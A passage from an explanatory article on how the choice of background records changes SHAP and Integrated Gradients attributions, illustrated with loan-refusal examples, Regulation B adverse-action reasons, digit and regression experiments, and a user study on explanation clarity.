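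Under the lender's refusal rule, records A, B and C are all counterfactuals for the refused applicant. With all three as the background, SHAP assigns 0.5 each to debt and missed payments. With only the nearest one, the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. SHAP assigns all the credit to debt if B is nearest, or to missed payments if C is nearest.

### Records with average predictions

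In July 2026, Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposed a background of real records whose predictions are all close to the model's average. The question is then why the model gave this output rather than its average one. For a model that outputs a single number, the steps are:

1. Run the model on every training record and calculate the average output.
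2. Subtract this average from each record's output to get its gap.
3. Choose a background size, such as 100, and take that many records with gaps closest to zero.
4. Sort all the records by output and slide this block of 100 up or down until its average gap is as close to zero as possible.
5. Give the selected records to SHAP as the background and report any remaining gap.

The lender's linear risk score averages 0.85 over the four past records. For a background of two records, the method selects B and C, whose scores of 0.7 and 1.0 have the same average. The refused applicant's attributions are 0.3 for debt and 0.15 for missed payments, the same as with all four records. They match because the model is linear and B and C have the same average debt and missed payments as the whole group. In general, the two backgrounds give attributions with the same total but can divide it differently among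 the features.

The method can also use another reference output. To explain why an applicant was on the wrong side of a threshold, the analyst selects records with scores near the threshold. To explain why a digit classifier labels an image a five rather than a nine, the analyst would select images for which the scores for five and nine are nearly equal and no other digit scores higher.

Selecting records by output may prevent some of the cancellation in Merrick and Taly's bike rental example, because a background of hours with near-average predictions would leave out both the quietest and the busiest hours. But backgrounds with similar outputs can still produce very different attributions. Two groups in the example had average predictions of 131 and 128 rentals, yet the hour's attribution was 31 against one and −57 against the other.

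### A regression with a known answer

Hentschel first tested the method on the model

f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2, so the average prediction is also 2. At the mean input (0, 0), however, the model predicts only 1.

The two features do not interact, so each attribution is the feature's own contribution minus that contribution's average in the background:

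- φ₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − average of (x₁ − 1)² in the background
- φ₂ = x₂ − average of x₂ in the background

Hentschel explained a large number of records with five backgrounds and averaged the attributions:

| Background | Average output of the background | Average attribution of x₁ | Average attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One constructed neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
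| 100 random records | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 100 simulated neutral records | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| 101 selected records | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The attributions in the neutral rows add up to about 0.06 instead of zero because the explained records had an average prediction of about 2.06.

The simulated and selected records give almost the same result, which shows that the selection can find suitable records without a model of how the features are distributed. Since both backgrounds follow the same definition of neutrality, their agreement does not show that neutral records are the right comparison.

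The constructed point is a weak alternative. Its attributions match those from a point with both features at about 1.62, their 95th percentile, where few records lie. The model's output falls and then rises as x₁ increases, so the model does not meet the monotonicity condition of Izzo and colleagues. A second point, with both features at about −0.62 (their 27th percentile), also has an output of 2. Using it would reverse both signs, giving average attributions of about −0.55 for x₁ and 0.61 for x₂. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on a single neutral point, but the large values in the table partly reflect which point Hentschel used.

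### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each with 8 by 8 pixels. Hentschel trained a neural network that classified 98.15% of the test images correctly. The network gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and the neutral output is the average set of scores. The table shows how far each background's average scores were from it, in standardized units:

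| Background | Distance from the neutral output |
|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 |
| Mean image | 0.83 |
| 100 simulated images | 0.28 |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 |
| 100 selected training images | 0.16 |

The black image is far from neutral by this standard, even though it contains no ink. The selected images' advantage over the random ones is less impressive, because a random sample's distance shrinks as the sample grows. Fewer than 300 random images would typically come as close as the 100 selected ones. All the training images together have a distance of zero, because their average defines the neutral output.

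Each of the selected images is meant to be close to neutral, not just their average. But a network that is right 98% of the time usually gives one digit a much higher score than the others. The images closest to neutral are therefore probably atypical and ambiguous, such as a badly written seven that could be a one.

The companion paper *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to Integrated Gradients and tests it on house sales in Ames, Iowa. The overall importance of the features was almost the same with neutral homes as with a random sample of all homes, with a correlation of 0.996. But replacing either the random sample or the mean home with neutral homes changed the most important feature for 17% to 20% of individual homes, and nobody knows which explanations were better.

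### No variation between runs

When the background was 100 random digit images, drawing a new sample changed the attributions by about 10% of their typical size, and explanations from two samples shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. The selected images gave identical explanations every time.

Using a fixed rule eliminates variation, just as fixing the random seed would. The black image and the mean image also produced no variation in Hentschel's experiment, although they were the furthest from neutral.

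The regression shows that a stable result can still contain sampling error. With 101 selected records, the attribution of x₂ was −0.56. Hentschel repeated the regression in the companion paper with a million records, and the average attributions were 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂. The results are comparable because Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same attributions for this model. The difference of 0.12 for x₂ is about what chance would produce, since the standard error for 101 neutral records is about 0.10.

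Hentschel acknowledges that the method removes only the variation that comes from drawing the background. A new training sample or a retrained model would change the predictions, and therefore which records count as neutral. An analyst can measure this remaining variation by repeatedly resampling the data, refitting the model and reselecting the neutral records.

Neutral records can also reduce sampling error if their attributions vary less. In the regression, the attributions' variance was 7 across all records and 1.83 across neutral ones, so a random background would need almost four times as many records as a neutral one for the same precision. In the companion paper's digit experiment, it would need only about 8% more.

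### Average attributions that are not zero

When the background is the whole population, each feature's attributions average exactly zero across that population for any model. This is because comparing Ann with Bob gives the opposite attributions to comparing Bob with Ann, so the two cancel in the average.

With neutral records as the background, the averages in the regression were 0.44 and −0.44. Hentschel argues that these values reflect real structure in the model. Most records have a prediction below 2, because a few very large values of (x₁ − 1)² raise the average prediction. Records that reach 2 therefore tend to have a higher x₂ than a typical record.

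The numbers are correct for this comparison, but they are easy to misread. Suppose x₂ is standardized income. Someone with exactly average income would get an attribution of −0.44, which could be read as a sign that their income is low. It is low only compared with people who have average predictions. A chart of the averages might also suggest that income tends to lower the model's output, when the difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison group.

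This could help an analyst who wants to know how people with average predictions differ from everyone else, but comparing the two groups' feature values would show that more directly. For other readers, the explanation should at least state the group's average income next to the attribution.

### Neutral records can produce implausible composites

Choosing references by their output controls the base value but not the composite records, which Hentschel notes may still be unrealistic. For example, a composite can combine a 10-year-old's age with decades of employment taken from an adult whose predicted medical costs are average.

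A neutral reference can also contain values that are individually far from neutral. Record B has low debt but a missed payment, and these partly offset each other in its risk score. When the applicant's debt replaces B's, the missed payment remains, but B's low debt is no longer there to offset it.

In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) applies neutrality to each substitute value instead, requiring that knowing the substitute leave the probability of the predicted label unchanged. Failures to meet this condition are clearest in text. In a model that classifies film reviews, replacing "plot" with "script" in "plot is fun but vague" raised the probability of a negative review from 0.71 to 0.82, although neither word expresses an opinion. Lu notes that the condition is not sufficient, because a value that carries no information alone may carry some in combination with others.

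### Neutral on which scale?

A classifier can output a score, a probability or a yes/no decision, and a record that is neutral on one scale may not be neutral on another. In the hospital whose patients have a score of either −4 or 0, the average risk is 26%, but the average score corresponds to a risk of 12%. The analyst would look for neutral patients near 26% when using probabilities and near 12% when using scores.

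Hentschel's paper on SHAP averages a classifier's scores, while *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, dated 15 days later, averages the probabilities and converts the result back into a score. Both definitions are defensible, but they can select different records. The scale also affects the attributions. In a two-feature example from *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), the average record has attributions of zero for the log odds but positive ones for the probability and the yes/no decision. Near that record, the same feature can have a negative attribution on one scale and a positive one on another.

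### When no record has the average output

The refusal rule's average output is 0.25, but no record has that output. Hentschel requires the neutral output to lie between the lowest and highest predictions. An output of 0.25 meets this requirement, but the requirement guarantees only that some mixture of records has an average output of 0.25.

Suppose the lender has a large archive with equal numbers of all four kinds and wants 100 background records. The selection method starts with a block of 100 approved records, because their output of 0 is closer to 0.25 than 1 is. It then slides the block until it contains 75 approved records and 25 refused ones. The average output is then 0.25, although none of the records is neutral.

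All the approved records have the same output, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. Hentschel gives no rule for breaking such ties, and the order of the rows in the file could decide which records enter the background. The possible explanations for the refused applicant include:

| Approved records in the background | Base value | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 like A | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
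| 75 like B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 75 like C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

If the decision comes from an underlying score, the lender can avoid this problem by selecting records by score. If the model outputs only yes or no, the lender has to choose among the approved records by their features, and the neutral output doesn't help with that choice.

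## How would a lender choose a background to explain a refused loan?

A lender can choose the background by deciding which question the explanation should answer. The refused applicant, with debt at 50% of income and one missed payment, could reasonably ask at least three. Under the refusal rule, each has a different answer:

| Why did the lender refuse me when it approved... | Background | Debt | Missed payments |
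|---|---|---|---|
| other applicants? | A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| someone who had also missed a payment? | B | 1 | 0 |
| someone with equally high debt? | C | 0 | 1 |

Debt and the missed payment are tied as the main reason for the refusal in the first row. The main reason is debt in the second row and the missed payment in the third.

The comparison with B is the most practical for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because they can pay off debt but cannot undo a missed payment. If the missed payment is an error in the credit record, the comparison with C is more useful, because it shows that the error alone caused the refusal.

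Albini and colleagues would compare a customer who has new accounts and no mortgage with other such customers, not with average customers, many of whom own homes.

Lenders often use a single reference instead of a group. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, discuss several ways to choose one:

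- The best or nearly best value of every feature is a common choice, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable.
- The nearest point at which the model would approve the loan shows the applicant the smallest sufficient change. However, this point differs between applicants, which makes it harder to explain to customers, and the approval boundary is itself an estimate.
- The nearest such point that changes only certain features suits applicants who can improve some things more easily than others. In the loan example, the lender could keep the missed payment and lower the debt to 40%. Debt then gets all the credit, as it does against B.

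### The comparison groups in Regulation B

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation.

When a lender refuses a loan based on a credit score, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons for the refusal. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The average can come from applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, or from all applicants.

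These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up the points an applicant gets for each factor. As in a linear model, a factor's SHAP attribution is the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average for that factor. The CFPB's two methods therefore rank the factors exactly as SHAP would with two different backgrounds.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the lender uses the linear risk score, 0.02 times the debt percentage plus 0.3 times the number of missed payments, and refuses anyone who scores above 1.0. The refused applicant scores 1.3. Of the four records, only record C scores exactly 1.0, the highest score the lender accepts.

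| Comparison group | Debt | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (A, B, C and D) | 0.3 | 0.15 | Debt |
| Applicants who only just passed (C) | 0 | 0.3 | Missed payments |

The interpretation accepts both methods, and the regulation doesn't require any particular one. It also leaves several other choices to the lender:

- **How close to the passing score is close enough.** The interpretation gives no figure for "slightly above".
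- **Which period to use.** The lender may calculate the averages during the development of the scoring system or during its use.
- **Whether another group is acceptable.** Other methods qualify if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either described method, but the interpretation does not define similarity. All approved applicants, or those who had also missed a payment, are not among the groups it describes.
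- **How to score a factor in a model with interactions.** The refusal rule gives debt no points of its own, because its effect depends on the missed payments. SHAP is one way to divide the joint effect, but the interpretation does not mention it.

The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a main reason for the refusal. The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

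If a system automatically refuses people because of particular negative factors, the lender must name those factors. This provision might apply to a lender whose rule is as simple as the one in the example. That lender could then name both debt and missed payments without calculating any attributions.

#### Changes since 2022

The rules on reasons for refusal have not changed, although other parts of Regulation B have. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the recent history. In 2022, the CFPB advised lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this advice in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, but the duty and the official interpretation remained in place.

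The CFPB then amended the regulation on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

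They may not be final, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over them on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Two groups of applicants who only just passed

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. A refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where the application fell short. Comparing the applicant with someone who passed easily would exaggerate how much they need to improve. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference near the boundary, but their illustration uses a more favorable one, with each feature at its 75th percentile.

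A lender that decides to use applicants who only just passed still has to choose among them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* compares two ways of doing this for 2,000 refused applicants in simulated credit data. One draws 50 people at random from those just inside the passing mark. The other takes the 50 people in the same range who are most similar to the refused applicant, according to the model.

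The main reason given for refusal changed for 32% of the refused applicants when the background changed from one reasonable group to another. It changed for only about 7% when the true formula behind the simulated data replaced the fitted model, so the choice of group mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The attributions below are in log odds of default.

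| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of available credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Attribution of overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution of card credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so card credit hardly distinguished them. Everyone in the similar group had also fallen behind on an account, so card credit was the largest remaining difference. This applicant had the largest change of this kind, so most others would show smaller ones.

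A lender would still need to turn "card credit" into a specific reason, because the calculation gives one value for the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use together. The applicant had about the same limit as the similar group but twice the balance, which suggests that the problem was the share in use.

### When a notice has room for only two reasons

Dividing a joint effect between features can also push an important reason off a short list. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5.

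SHAP splits the joint effect between the short history and the heavy use of credit, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

If the lender instead uses a background of approved people who also have short credit histories but differ from the applicant in the other three factors, credit use gets the full 4 and returns as the top reason on the list.

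Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by what each would change alone does not work in every case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would seem to have no effect.

### From the question to the report

A lender could explain a refusal in seven steps:

1. Write down the question, including the outcome to compare with.
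2. Define the comparison group and the period its records come from.
3. Draw a random sample from the group, or use all of it.
4. Compare the base value with the model's average output over the whole group.
5. Draw new samples and see whether the main reasons stay the same.
6. Repeat the calculation with one other defensible group.
7. Keep the background records, the random seed and the software version.

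Suppose the lender wants to explain why it refused the applicant when it approved others, and its model is the refusal rule. The comparison group is everyone it approved in a given year. The mix of these people can change from year to year, even if the model stays the same:

| Approved applicants | Like A | Like B | Like C | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
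| This year | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The main reason for the refusal changes from debt to missed payments when the background changes from last year's group to this year's. The lender should therefore choose the period before it sees any attributions. Here it chooses this year because that is when the applicant applied.

The lender then draws 400 records and gives them to the software as the background, because the software may otherwise use a default one. For example, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates a baseline by clustering the input data if the user doesn't supply one, according to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*.

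The base value should be 0, because the rule outputs 0 for everyone it approves. A base value of 0.05 would mean that the current model refuses 5% of the people in the sample. A loan officer may have overruled the model for those people, or an earlier model may have approved them. The lender would then have to decide whether "approved" means people who got a loan or people the current model would accept.

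This check can't detect that the software used only 100 of the 400 records, because the base value is the average output, which is 0 for any sample of people the rule approves. The lender has to check the software's sample size setting directly. If the output were a risk score, which varies among approved applicants, a smaller sample would usually change the base value.

Next, the lender redraws the sample to check whether the order of the features changes. Missed payments would come first in more than 99.9% of samples of 400 records, but debt would come first in about 5% of samples of 100. The order is therefore reliable for this group if the sample is large enough.

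For the second group, the lender uses approved applicants who had also missed a payment. Debt now gets an attribution of 1 and missed payments get 0, and more sampling cannot resolve this disagreement.

The notice should therefore name both debt and missed payments. If the lender also wants to describe the comparison, it could write: "Most people we approved this year had less debt than you, no missed payments, or both. We approved people who, like you, had missed a payment if they had less debt than you." The second sentence gives the applicant something to act on, unlike the attributions of 0.45 and 0.55.

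The lender's own file should contain the question, both group definitions, the attributions, their range across samples, and the items in step 7, so that someone else can repeat the calculation. A selectively chosen background can mislead an auditor, so the auditor should be able to specify the sample or check how the lender drew it.

### Do the explanations help the people who read them?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026) tested whether SHAP explanations help people judge cases. It compared eight ways of filling in absent features, using data on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews.

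Each case came with a model's risk score. The explanation was a chart of the four largest attributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The design was randomized, and participants didn't know which variant they were seeing. Some cases had no explanation.

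The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Source of the substitute values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal filling with whole records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
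| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional filling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably made decisions more accurate, but the estimates are imprecise. For features drawn separately, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit or a small harm is still possible.

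Several variants made people more confident without making them more accurate. The study treats this as a sign of automation bias, which means relying too heavily on software. Confidence rose most with conditional filling, generated counterfactuals and means, and hardly at all with random values.

The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the attributions quickly, and some of the estimates were poor. For the two variants that raised confidence most, conditional filling and generated counterfactuals, the estimates had the same top feature as a slower, more thorough calculation 63% and 53% of the time, respectively, compared with 80% to 90% for the other variants.

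Standard tests of explanations did not predict what people found clear. Restricting the background to records with outputs in a chosen range gave the most concentrated attributions and the best score in the Insertion test, but participants' odds of rating these explanations as clear were 32% below average.

That variant is closest to a lender's comparison with approved applicants, but the result may not apply to a refusal notice. The participants reviewed other people's cases and, because the study was blinded, did not know which group a chart used for comparison. A lender could test whether knowing the group matters by showing refused applicants the same reasons with and without a description of it, then asking them what they would need to change to get the loan.
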